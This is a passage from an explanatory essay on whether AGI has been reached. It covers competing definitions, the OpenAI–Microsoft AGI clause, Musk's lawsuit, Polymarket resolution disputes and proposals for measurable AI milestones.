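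His other argument has more practical force. In an ordinary grocery, a quick look is enough to identify an apple, but if you knew that many people had been making convincing fake fruit, you would be right to look harder. In the same way, a good answer is weaker evidence of intelligence when it comes from a machine that learned from vast amounts of human writing than when it comes from a person without a phone. This is a sensible reply to the charge that critics hold machines to a double standard. But it justifies testing models on unfamiliar problems rather than disregarding their behaviour, and Astra has since done well on unfamiliar games.

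Another commenter, Daniel Story, accused the four of changing their standard halfway through. They define general intelligence by what humans can do, then call it "anthropocentric" to expect a machine to control a body. They had argued that people would call a disembodied alien on the radio intelligent, and that Stephen Hawking's disability did not reduce his intelligence. Story replied that the alien might be intelligent without meeting their own definition, which requires the ability to do almost all of what a human mind can do. His objection succeeds only if controlling a body counts as a cognitive task and is too important to be one of the exceptions that "almost all" allows.

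### The case that it isn't

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied to the article in *Nature* and published a longer version online. Their paper *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argues that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including new ones. They cite a 2007 definition by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter, based on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their view, people who say AGI has arrived have replaced that meaning with success on tests.

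They think test results are a poor substitute because companies can train models on the test or similar material. The models may then fail in real situations that differ only slightly from the test. The three cite medical studies in which models answered correctly even when key information was missing, which suggests they weren't using it. Small changes to the questions also made the models unreliable.

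They also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they have never seen, without any wider ability to reason. In a study of their own, language models often agreed with human judges about which news sources were reliable. But when the evidence was limited or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers.

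This example doesn't quite support their conclusion that behaviour alone reveals nothing about the underlying process, because the researchers found the difference by observing how confident the models were when the evidence was poor. Chen and his colleagues could accept the finding and reply that a better test had exposed a weakness. They might also say, as they do when critics object that models make things up, that people are often overconfident too. A commenter on Daily Nous anticipated this reply, arguing that a philosophy professor can usually say which of their answers might be wrong, whereas a language model's errors are completely unpredictable by comparison.

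Some of the reply to *Nature* is already out of date. The three played down AI's proofs of open problems as quickly recombining known techniques, partly because some of the problems were obscure, an objection that does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis. They also cited an estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, but this was a forecast from 2025, and slow adoption could keep the gains small even if AI were very capable.

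Their points about autonomy and reliability have held up better. They wrote that models had no persistent goals, struggled with long tasks and depended on people to set up and correct their work. Chen and his colleagues agree that models don't form their own goals, but deny that intelligence requires this. They compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, thought this reply far too short. He wrote that, on a plausible view, a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and adapt as it pursues them.

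Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI soon but doesn't believe anyone has built it. In October 2026 he said it could arrive in two to three years, having said five to ten the previous December. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* lists what he described as missing in an interview that April: models don't update what they know after each new experience, lose track of information over long tasks, and make basic reasoning mistakes although they can solve very hard problems. He also acknowledged that he had used urgent language partly to make governments take the technology seriously, so his forecasts may serve a purpose besides prediction.

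These gaps matter because people ordinarily rely on each other to learn a job and then keep doing it properly. GPT-6.2 Astra illustrates the problem of consistency. By OpenAI's figures, it answered 62.5 percent of the questions in a test of financial and business analysis correctly on all five attempts. If the questions were equally hard and the attempts independent, it must have been right about 91 percent of the time on any one attempt, because

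0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91 ≈ 0.62

A colleague who is right nine times out of ten is useful, but someone still has to check their work. A human analyst would make mistakes on these questions too, and without a human score for comparison, we can't tell whether Astra makes more.

The best answer to Hassabis is that a person with a serious memory disorder can still be generally intelligent. David Duffy made roughly this point on Daily Nous when he compared language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have trouble forming new memories. The comparison supports the claim that models are intelligent more than the claim that they match people. Someone with severe Korsakoff's can hold a good conversation but usually can't keep a demanding job, so a machine with the same difficulty would not meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

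Hassabis has also proposed a far harder test. According to Free Press Journal's *It's Soon* (2026), he would train a system on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Almost nobody alive could pass this test, so it makes sense only if AGI has to cover everything that any human mind has achieved, whereas Chen compares the machine with an individual person.

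In November, Shane Legg, now DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent, Inc. Russia reported after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This forecast implies that he doesn't think AGI is already here. Legg helped write both the 2007 definition that Marcus and his co-authors rely on and DeepMind's Levels of AGI, so his opinion is useful evidence of how close AI is to meeting them. However, he and Hassabis work for a competitor of OpenAI, which gives them a reason not to agree that OpenAI reached AGI first.

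### Which of these differences could evidence settle?

Chen's group and Marcus's group both accept that the models they were discussing had passed difficult exams, made things up and started work only when someone asked. They disagree about whether a system that never sets its own goals can deserve the term "general intelligence". Much of this argument about goals disappears if we stop using the term, as Chalmers recommends.

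People still disagree about whether success on tests carries over to unfamiliar situations. Researchers could answer this factual question by giving models work that resembles nothing in their training.

| Disagreement | About facts or the word? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Do high scores carry over to unfamiliar real work? | Facts | Trials in workplaces on tasks that nobody has published |
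| Can a model learn a job and do it reliably for months? | Facts | The same trials over a longer period, with people for comparison |
| Are there simple mental tasks that a child can do and the best model can't? | Facts | An open search for examples, such as Walsh expects to succeed |
| Must AGI match one person or everything people have achieved? | The word | Saying which comparison is meant |
| Does the software around a model count as part of it? | The word | Reporting both kinds of score, as ARC Prize now does |
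| Does AGI need a body or goals of its own? | The word | Separate names for systems with and without them |
| Does it matter how a system arrives at its answers? | Both | Studies of how models work, then a decision about whether it matters |

Even "general" has more than one sense. Psychologists use "general intelligence" for a statistical pattern in which people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer looked for the same pattern in 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025, and found it. In the 19 models with results on the same five tests, a single factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 60 percent in people. Krakauer concludes that the models have general intelligence in this strict sense.

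But the factor weakened as companies built models that specialised in reasoning. On a set of four tests, it accounted for 92 percent of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64 percent among those from late 2024 onwards. The later figure comes from only four models, so Krakauer treats it as provisional. The early figures may also be too high, because newer models tended to be better at everything. In any case, a group of weak models could show this pattern as clearly as a group of strong ones, so we can't use it to judge whether AI has reached the human level.

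Better evidence would change some people's verdicts much more than others'. Suppose a model joined an ordinary office, learned the work over a year, and made no more mistakes than its colleagues. Hassabis would have to give up much of his list of what is missing, and Marcus and his co-authors would lose their best argument about reliability. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived when machines acquired language, so neither this success nor a bad failure would give him a reason to change his mind.

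## What happens when a contract or a bet depends on the answer?

Agüera y Arcas and Marcus can keep disagreeing about AGI because neither will owe the other money when the question is settled. But from 2019 to 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreements that gave them different rights before and after AGI. They might eventually have needed a resolution, which is a formal ruling on whether the event named in a contract, forecast or bet has occurred, but they never got one.

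### What Microsoft stood to lose

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would pay its costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Willison (2026) collected this and later versions of the wording in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Licensing only pre-AGI technologies suited a non-profit whose mission was to make AGI benefit everyone, because it could sell what it built along the way and still keep AGI itself out of any one company's hands.

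By 2023 OpenAI had stated on its website that the six members of its non-profit's board would determine when the company had "attained AGI", and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover any system that qualified. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that it was unusual for a board to rule on something so specific, though he saw no legal obstacle. He thought a big dispute was possible if OpenAI was sincere about its mission, because the mission could conflict directly with Microsoft's interest in profit.

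The board would presumably have used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which depends on how well a system does economically valuable work. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* points out that it is unclear whether anyone could measure this before companies put a system to work, or while legal and ethical worries slowed its use. A board member who wanted to delay the ruling could always have asked for more evidence.

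### A test of $100 billion

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a more exact test in 2023. According to documents that OpenAI had given investors, it would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, which came to about $100 billion. The companies had not published the agreement, and accounts of it differ slightly. The passage that Willison quotes mentions only the profit test, while The Decoder describes that test as an addition to the charter's definition.

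Earning $100 billion is a strange test for AGI. A narrow system that only placed advertisements could in principle pass it, and a machine that matched people at everything might earn much less if a rival gave away something similar. The test makes more sense as a way to protect investors, whose profits OpenAI had capped. Under it, they could expect to receive their full share before AGI ended anyone's rights.

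The $100 billion threshold was also open to interpretation, because a system could have the "ability" to generate that much before it had done so. Microsoft could have rejected a forecast from OpenAI and insisted on actual financial results. At the time, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. A source also told The Information that Microsoft would have access to whatever OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If so, Microsoft had less to fear from an early declaration of AGI than the published wording suggested.

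### The panel that never had to rule

By 2025, the companies' private expectations had diverged. OpenAI executives, including Altman, believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, according to a press report summarised by OODA Loop, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach AGI. Microsoft wanted to remove the clause. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft was worried about a premature declaration, since OpenAI alone could make one.

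On 28 October 2025 they signed a new agreement. OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft (2025) listed what would depend on the panel:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and to offering OpenAI's models to developers through its Azure cloud service, would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
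- Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end on verification or after 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft no longer risked losing the models themselves, because its licence to them now ran through 2032 and included any that came after AGI.

A great deal of money still depended on the panel. The revenue share was reportedly about 20 percent, so a verified AGI would have saved OpenAI about $2 billion on every $10 billion of revenue. Yet the companies did not say who would sit on the panel, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that it was unclear what definition the panel would use. On 27 February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that "the contractual definition of AGI" and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged, but they again did not publish the definition.

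Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI and Microsoft amended the agreement. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would pay it a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but up to a total cap. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but gave up exclusivity, and it stopped paying a revenue share to OpenAI.

| | OpenAI's website, 2023 | Agreement of October 2025 | Amendment of April 2026 |
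|---|---|---|---|
| Who rules on AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares, a panel verifies | No ruling mentioned |
| Microsoft's licence to the models | Pre-AGI technology only | Through 2032, AGI included | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Pre-AGI technology only | Until AGI | Licence no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Not stated | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a cap |

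The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison and The Verge took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause no longer applied. They are very likely right about the payments and the exclusive rights, but the companies did not say what happened to the separate deadline for research methods.

When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September 2026, his claim no longer affected what OpenAI owed Microsoft. Under the terms of the previous autumn, Microsoft would have had good reason to challenge the claim.

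Nadella had dismissed the idea of a company declaring for itself that it had reached the milestone, and a few months later, in August 2025, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term." The Decoder found it ironic that the two chief executives then signed a contract in October that relied on the term. A term that both sides consider vague can still be useful in a contract if they expect to renegotiate before anyone has to apply it.

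### Musk asks a court to decide

On 29 February 2024, Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and had given it tens of millions of dollars, sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in San Francisco. He chiefly accused them of breaking a founding agreement to develop AGI for humanity rather than for profit. Part of the case depended on whether AGI already existed, because Microsoft's licence did not cover it. In *Complaint*, Musk (2024) asked for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence" and is therefore outside the licence. He wanted the same finding for Q*, a system that OpenAI was reportedly developing and that few people outside the company knew anything about.

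His evidence for GPT-4 was its exam results and a paper by Microsoft researchers, who had written that the model could reasonably be viewed as an early version of AGI. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, in the 99th on the verbal section of the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, and 77 percent on an exam for advanced sommeliers.

Neither piece of evidence is enough to show that GPT-4 is AGI. The researchers called it an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of AGI, and a contract that excludes AGI doesn't obviously exclude an incomplete version. Musk concluded from the exams that GPT-4 surpassed humans "on a wide variety of economically valuable tasks", but passing a sommelier exam doesn't show that it can do a sommelier's job, which includes tasting wine. The charter also sets a higher standard than Musk's conclusion, because it requires a system to be highly autonomous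 and to outperform people at *most* economically valuable work.

Musk also argued that OpenAI could not be trusted to decide whether it had reached AGI. The board had dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days and most of the board members then left. The complaint alleged that the new members had little expertise in AI and that Altman had picked them with Microsoft's approval. It said they would have "every reason to delay" a finding of AGI and would keep putting it off.

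In 2025 Microsoft reportedly had the opposite worry, that OpenAI would declare AGI too soon. Musk assumed that the board would serve Microsoft's interests, while the 2025 reports suggest that OpenAI was willing to pursue its own. In both accounts, whoever controlled OpenAI's board could decide a question in which OpenAI had a large financial interest.

No court answered the question. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reports that Musk dropped the suit the day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, and that the court closed the case without prejudice. That left him free to sue again, and he did so in federal court later in 2024. In his new complaint, excerpted in HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*, he asked the judge to declare Microsoft's licence void or, failing that, to decide whether GPT-4, two of its successors and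 OpenAI's next models were AGI.

On 1 May 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk's emails with OpenAI's founders did not amount to an express contract, but she let him pursue the claim that their conduct had created an implied one, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* (2025). The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. They did not rule on the merits, as Goldman (2026) notes in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims on 18 May, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Bloomberg Law described the case as heading to appeal with its core claims untested.

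A court can end a lawsuit about AGI without defining AGI, and judges generally prefer to rule on simple grounds, such as a missed deadline. Even a ruling for Musk would have settled only what "AGI" meant in one licence.

### How a prediction market reaches an answer

The question is harder to avoid in a prediction market. On Polymarket, the best-known one, people trade shares in the answer to a question such as whether a politician will resign by June. A Yes share pays $1 if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no, and a No share does the reverse. If Yes shares trade at 30 cents, traders put the chance of a yes at roughly 30 percent. When the question closes, Polymarket has to pay one side with the other side's money.

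Polymarket left most of its rulings in 2025 to UMA, a separate system that runs on a blockchain and whose users hold tokens that give them votes. A disputed question went through these steps:

1. Polymarket published the question with a deadline, a paragraph of rules and a source of evidence, often "a consensus of credible reporting".
2. Once somebody thought the answer was known, they proposed it to UMA and put down a deposit, typically $750.
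3. Anyone who disagreed had about two hours to challenge the proposal with a deposit of their own. If nobody did, the answer stood.
4. After a first challenge, the process started again with a new proposal.
5. After a second challenge, UMA's token holders debated the question and voted in secret. Each vote counted in proportion to the tokens behind it.
6. Polymarket paid out according to the vote. Voters on the winning side earned a reward, and those on the losing side forfeited a little of their stake.

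Polymarket could also publish a clarification of its rules while a question was open, and UMA's voters were expected to follow it. If a question had no clear answer, the voters could split the money evenly.

In the last step, a voter earns the reward by agreeing with the other voters, whatever the truth is. This does no harm when the facts are plain, because everyone expects everyone else to vote for the truth. But if the wording is vague, voters have to guess which reading the rest will choose, and a clarification from Polymarket or a comment from a large token holder may sway them more than a good argument.

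Most questions never get as far as a vote. UMA's developers have put the share of answers that anyone challenges in the low single digits of percent. That average hides a lot, because many of Polymarket's questions are about sports results and the prices of cryptocurrencies, where there is little to argue about. Suppose that 2 percent of all answers are challenged, that four-fifths of questions are of this easy kind, and that people challenge 0.5 percent of those. The rate among the rest must then be

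(0.02 − 0.8 × 0.005) ÷ 0.2 = 0.08

or 8 percent. These numbers are invented, apart from the rough overall rate, but they show why a low average says little about a question on AGI. It also counts a question with $5,000 at stake the same as one with $50 million.

Formal challenges arise only after somebody proposes an answer, so they come when a market ends or when an event seems to have met its terms early. Before that, traders may interpret the terms differently for months without noticing, as people did with "AGI" while it was far away.

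### Did Zelensky wear a suit?

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, wore military-style clothes in public after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and in February 2025 a reporter at the White House asked him why he didn't wear a suit. That spring Polymarket opened a question on whether he would wear one before July. The rules did not define a suit, but said the question would resolve to Yes if a consensus of credible reporting showed that he had been photographed or filmed "wearing a suit" between 22 May and 30 June.

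In late June he came to a NATO summit in The Hague in a black jacket with matching trousers and a dark shirt. Many news outlets called it a suit. Others thought it looked more like a smart version of his usual field jacket. Derek Guy, a well-known menswear writer, said it was technically a suit because the jacket and trousers were cut from the same cloth, but it was not what most people picture when they hear the word.

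Traders exchanged more than $200 million of shares in the question of whether Zelensky had worn a suit. That figure counts a share again each time it changes hands, so the amount people could lose was much smaller. Somebody proposed resolving the question as Yes, and others challenged the proposal. Polymarket then clarified that a consensus of credible reporting had not confirmed that he had worn a suit. UMA's voters settled on No in July.

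The dispute about the clothes was verbal by Chalmers's test. Everyone had seen the same photographs, and without the word "suit" they could disagree only about how newspapers had described the clothes. Polymarket had tried to avoid the problem by deferring to a consensus of the press, but "consensus" was vague too. People who had bet on Yes listed many outlets that had used the word "suit", and objected that Polymarket had not explained how many more a consensus required.

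Some bettors also alleged that large token holders among UMA's voters had money on No. Voters can bet on the questions they decide and don't have to reveal their names, so outsiders couldn't easily prove or disprove the allegation. That is a serious fault in a system for settling bets, even if the allegation was false.

A more troubling case had occurred in March. A question with about $7 million of trading asked whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. UMA resolved it to Yes, although the two governments had not yet reached a deal, after one holder cast about 5 million tokens, roughly a quarter of the vote, from several accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its own clarification but gave no refunds. The dispute arose because voters got a fairly plain fact wrong, not because a word was vague.

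The ruling on Zelensky's outfit decided who got paid, but it didn't settle what counts as a suit. In August he visited the White House again in a similar black jacket, and the reporter who had criticised his clothes in February told him he looked fabulous in that suit.

### Did the United States invade Venezuela?

On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed sites in and around Caracas, seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face criminal charges. Trump then said that the United States would "run" the country for a time. Polymarket users had bet more than $10 million on whether the US would invade Venezuela, across several deadlines.

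This time the rules defined the main word. The question would resolve to Yes if the United States began "a military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". Polymarket decided that the raid did not qualify. In its clarification, it called the operation a "snatch-and-extract mission". It also said that Trump's remark about running the country, which he made while referring to talks with the Venezuelan government, was not enough to make the raid an invasion.

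Many bettors were furious. One asked whether the operation didn't count as an invasion because the soldiers had been quick and had killed few people. In ordinary English, sending troops into a foreign capital and carrying off the country's president could fairly be called an invasion, so a bettor who had read only the question's headline could reasonably have expected to win.

The rules support Polymarket's position, though not overwhelmingly. The troops left within hours, and Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over the government, so the United States did not hold any territory. But the rules require only an *intention* to establish control, and the American president had just announced that he intended to run the country. One could also argue that the soldiers controlled a "portion" of Venezuela for an hour, while they held the compound and removed Maduro from it.

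With the definition in place, traders no longer had to ask what "invade" means, but they now had to ask what Trump intended and how much control counts. Trump's intention is at least partly a question of fact, which is an improvement on the suit. Polymarket also had a question on whether Maduro would be out of office by the end of January, which the raid settled without much trouble. A trader who wanted to bet on American action against Maduro could have won on that question and lost on the other with the same prediction.

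### The price of a strained reading

A trader may profit from defending a bad interpretation that could only embarrass someone arguing about AGI on a web forum. Suppose Yes shares pay $1 if the judges rule yes, but cost 5 cents because nearly everyone thinks the answer is no. A trader finds a reading of the rules that has a 10 percent chance of persuading the judges. Ten thousand shares cost $500 and bring in $1,000 on average, so the trader has a reason to buy them and argue for that reading even if he thinks it is wrong.

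Judges who can bet have the same incentive. Suppose a voter would forfeit $1,000 for ending up in the minority but has $50,000 on No. Voting No against the evidence would be profitable if it had more than a 2 percent chance of swinging the result. A larger penalty would help, but it would also punish honest voters who read an ambiguous question differently from the majority. Barring judges from betting is simpler, but it requires knowing who they are. The economists on the NBER's dating committee are publicly named, so people can at least look for conflicts of interest.

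Because traders are betting on the ruling, a market's price doesn't directly measure the chance of the event. If *q* is the chance that the event happens, *a* the chance that the judges say yes if it does, and *b* the chance that they say yes if it doesn't, then a Yes share is worth

*q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

dollars. Somebody 95 percent sure that Zelensky had worn a suit, but who expected the voters to agree only one time in ten, should have paid no more than about 10 cents. For a question with a sharp criterion, *a* is close to 1 and *b* to 0, so the price is close to *q*. For AGI they could be far from it. If people thought there was a 20 percent chance of AGI by some date, a 90 percent chance that judges would recognise it and a 15 percent chance that they would accept a false claim, Yes shares would trade at 30 cents. A newspaper might then report that the market put the chance of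 AGI at 30 percent.

OpenAI and Microsoft avoided this kind of dispute because there were only two of them and each had something the other wanted. They could agree to replace the question of whether the milestone had been reached with a date and a cap. Thousands of strangers on opposite sides of a bet can't renegotiate that way, so someone has to rule, even when the question was badly written.

Suppose a market had asked whether OpenAI would announce before the end of 2026 that it had achieved AGI. The judges would still have had to interpret OpenAI's statements, although that looks safer than judging whether AGI exists. They would have had to decide whether "Welcome to the AGI era" was an announcement, whether Brockman was speaking for the company, and whether an AGI era can begin before anyone has achieved AGI.

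## How should a milestone be defined so that one can judge it?

It is easier to settle whether OpenAI has announced AGI than whether AGI exists, but fewer people care about the first question. Anyone who defines a milestone faces a similar trade-off. A precise test may measure the wrong thing, while a definition that captures what people care about may never let them settle whether the milestone has been reached.

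### A test written in advance

Mathematics shows how well a precise test can work. When Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in the Lean language, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis. Checkers used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement and not an easier one, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Lean has had bugs, so they also ran the proof through checkers written in other programming languages, which are unlikely to share them, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. None of these checks required anyone to decide whether Claude, which helped with the proof, understood it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof within about a day, Mint's *Two separate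 maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported.

Even here there was a second standard, set by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for the problem. It considers a solution only after it has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. On 22 November its website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved. The Clay rules are slower, but they come closer to what mathematicians want from a proof. In International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, hopes for a "Rosetta Stone" connecting different branches of the subject. That would require people to understand the proof as well as know that it is correct.

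General intelligence has no formal statement to check a system against, so people who want a test have to pick tasks to stand in for it. The best-known attempt is on the forecasting site Metaculus, where Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked when a single system would meet four conditions:

- It passes a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest.
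- It gets at least 90 percent on a robust set of Winograd schemas. These are short puzzles that take common sense, such as what "it" refers to in "The cup didn't fit in the box because it was too big."
- It does as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admissions test, working from images of the pages.
- It learns the 1984 Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, after less than 100 hours of play.

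The advantage is that some 1,700 people could forecast the same event and know roughly what they were forecasting. But the forecast date has kept moving later. When someone opened the play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the median forecast on Metaculus was 18 October 2025. By the end of August 2025 the median was 19 April 2027, and sixty days later it had moved another 181 days, to 17 October 2027. In July 2026 the site's list of questions showed August 2028.

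AI improved a great deal over that period, so the forecasters were probably learning about the test more than about AI. They also disagree about which condition is the obstacle. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the obstacle was the Turing test, the only condition in which people try to make the machine fail. According to gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick thought only the Atari game was left. But he credited different systems with different conditions, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, and the question requires one system to meet them all. Companies also have little commercial reason to train their best models on a game from 1984.

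One version of the rules required the system to have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training. A model trained on much of the internet has very likely seen more, so it could fail no matter how good it was at mathematics. The test could also be too easy. A forum comment, *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would be dangerous or catastrophic to humanity*, points out that somebody could fine-tune GPT-5 on these tasks. The result would be a single system that met the conditions but was probably worse at everything else.

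The question's name has also changed. Metaculus earlier called it *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, without the word "weakly". The site has a separate question about the first "general AI system", whose median in October 2025 was June 2033, more than five years later than for weakly general AI. A journalist who wants "the Metaculus date for AGI" has to choose between the two questions.

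Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that calling a system AGI is neither true nor false until the speaker specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them and what resources the system may use. For a finite list of tasks, his measure of general performance amounts to

G = sum of (share of each task × score on that task)

The mix of tasks in a test can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a model succeeds at 99 percent of routine office tasks and 20 percent of unfamiliar ones, and the pass mark is 90 percent. If nine tasks in ten are routine, the model scores 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.20, or about 91 percent, and passes. If half are routine, it scores about 60 percent and fails. Resources can also change the result, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

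Majumdar also proves that no computer program could correctly certify AGI, in his sense, for every possible system. The proof does not rule out a fair trial of one model on an agreed sample of tasks.

### Naming the consequence

The Metaculus question stopped reflecting why people care about AGI. Toner would start from those reasons and drop the word "AGI", much as Chalmers recommends for any disputed term. If people expect everything to change once AI reaches some point, she wants them to say which development would cause the change and why.

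| Milestone that Toner suggests | Why it would matter |
|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | AI could quickly build much better AI |
| AI as adaptable as humans | Many people could lose their jobs permanently |
| AI that needs no humans for energy or chips | It could do without people |
| AI that is conscious or otherwise has moral status | People would have to treat it very differently |

Some of these would be much easier to judge than others. Machines that ran their own power stations and chip factories would be easy to recognise, but there is no accepted test for consciousness, and "as adaptable as humans" doesn't specify which humans or how long they have to adapt. Toner also suggests more vivid signs, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. Few people would dispute that sign, but by the time it appeared it would be too late to prepare.

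Toner recommends the term "superintelligence" for people who only want to say that AI still has a long way to go. Elon Musk declared that milestone reached in November 2026, in a reply on X to a joke about the Riemann hypothesis. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he named no model and gave no specific evidence. Yann LeCun, in his reply about self-driving cars, called it "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". NDTV reported that one user told LeCun he sounded like the people who had mocked ChatGPT in 2024 for miscounting the letters in "strawberry".

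A famous proof shows extraordinary ability in one area, and LeCun's car shows a weakness in another, so neither settles whether AI is far smarter than humans in most or all ways. Both men could accept the proof and the car's limits and still disagree about the word "superintelligence", as people do with "AGI". The claim also conflicted with forecasts. In October 2025, forecasters on a related Metaculus question expected the first superintelligence about 33 months after weakly general AI, which had still not officially arrived in July 2026.

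One post by Musk doesn't prove Toner wrong. The month before that post, Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, had estimated that superintelligence was a year to 18 months away. Most people probably still agree that it lies ahead, but the word "superintelligence" may not stay useful for long.

"Singularity" also lacks an agreed definition. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman both said in the summer of 2026 that it had been reached. The article describes it as the point where people can no longer keep up with how fast AI improves itself, whereas Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* describes it as the point beyond which nobody can predict the technology's progress. Gary Marcus objected that the executives making the claim hadn't defined the term.

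Automated AI research is a more specific milestone, but it is hard to judge because the companies assess themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claimed that the company had an "automated research intern" and described its progress towards "RSI", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself. Willison (2026) wrote of RSI, "I think it's their new AGI," and noted that the post never spelled out the abbreviation.

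Anthropic reported that same month that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. It used its own models to make the ratings. In June it had given a simpler figure, also its own, that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of its code. But code is only part of research, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human review then became the bottleneck. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

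1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If writing code takes 40 percent of a team's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the team as a whole works only about 1.6 times as fast.

### If there is no milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 on their site AI Snake Oil that AGI is not a milestone under any definition. They contrast it with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project's scientists could tell whether they had succeeded by whether the bomb exploded, and its use affected the war and world politics almost at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to have no such obvious moment or immediate effect.

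Their main reason is that a technology changes the economy only as people adopt it. Companies have to build products, train staff and reorganise work, and governments have to change laws. With electricity and computers this took decades. They also find a flaw in each common way of defining AGI:

- A definition based on effects, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, describes the world as much as the machine. No AI can replace a medical researcher if society refuses to let AI run experiments on people.
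- A definition based on how the system works inside is hard to apply, because researchers can't easily see whether a model understands anything. Tests like Turing's were meant to reveal this, but machines have passed them without it.
- A definition based on test scores encourages companies to build systems that beat the test without being useful.

They conclude that people could only recognise AGI in retrospect, after seeing what it did to the world.

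A moment can matter a great deal even if nobody notices it. In The Week's article, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the singularity to falling into a black hole, where everything looks the same to the person falling as they pass the point of no return. Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that AGI would be hard to observe, but they need a separate argument to show that no particular level of AI is especially important.

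That argument depends on distinguishing what a system can do (its capability), such as proving a theorem, from what people allow it to do (its power), such as ordering materials or directing an experiment. According to the argument, people can decide not to give AI power, however capable it becomes.

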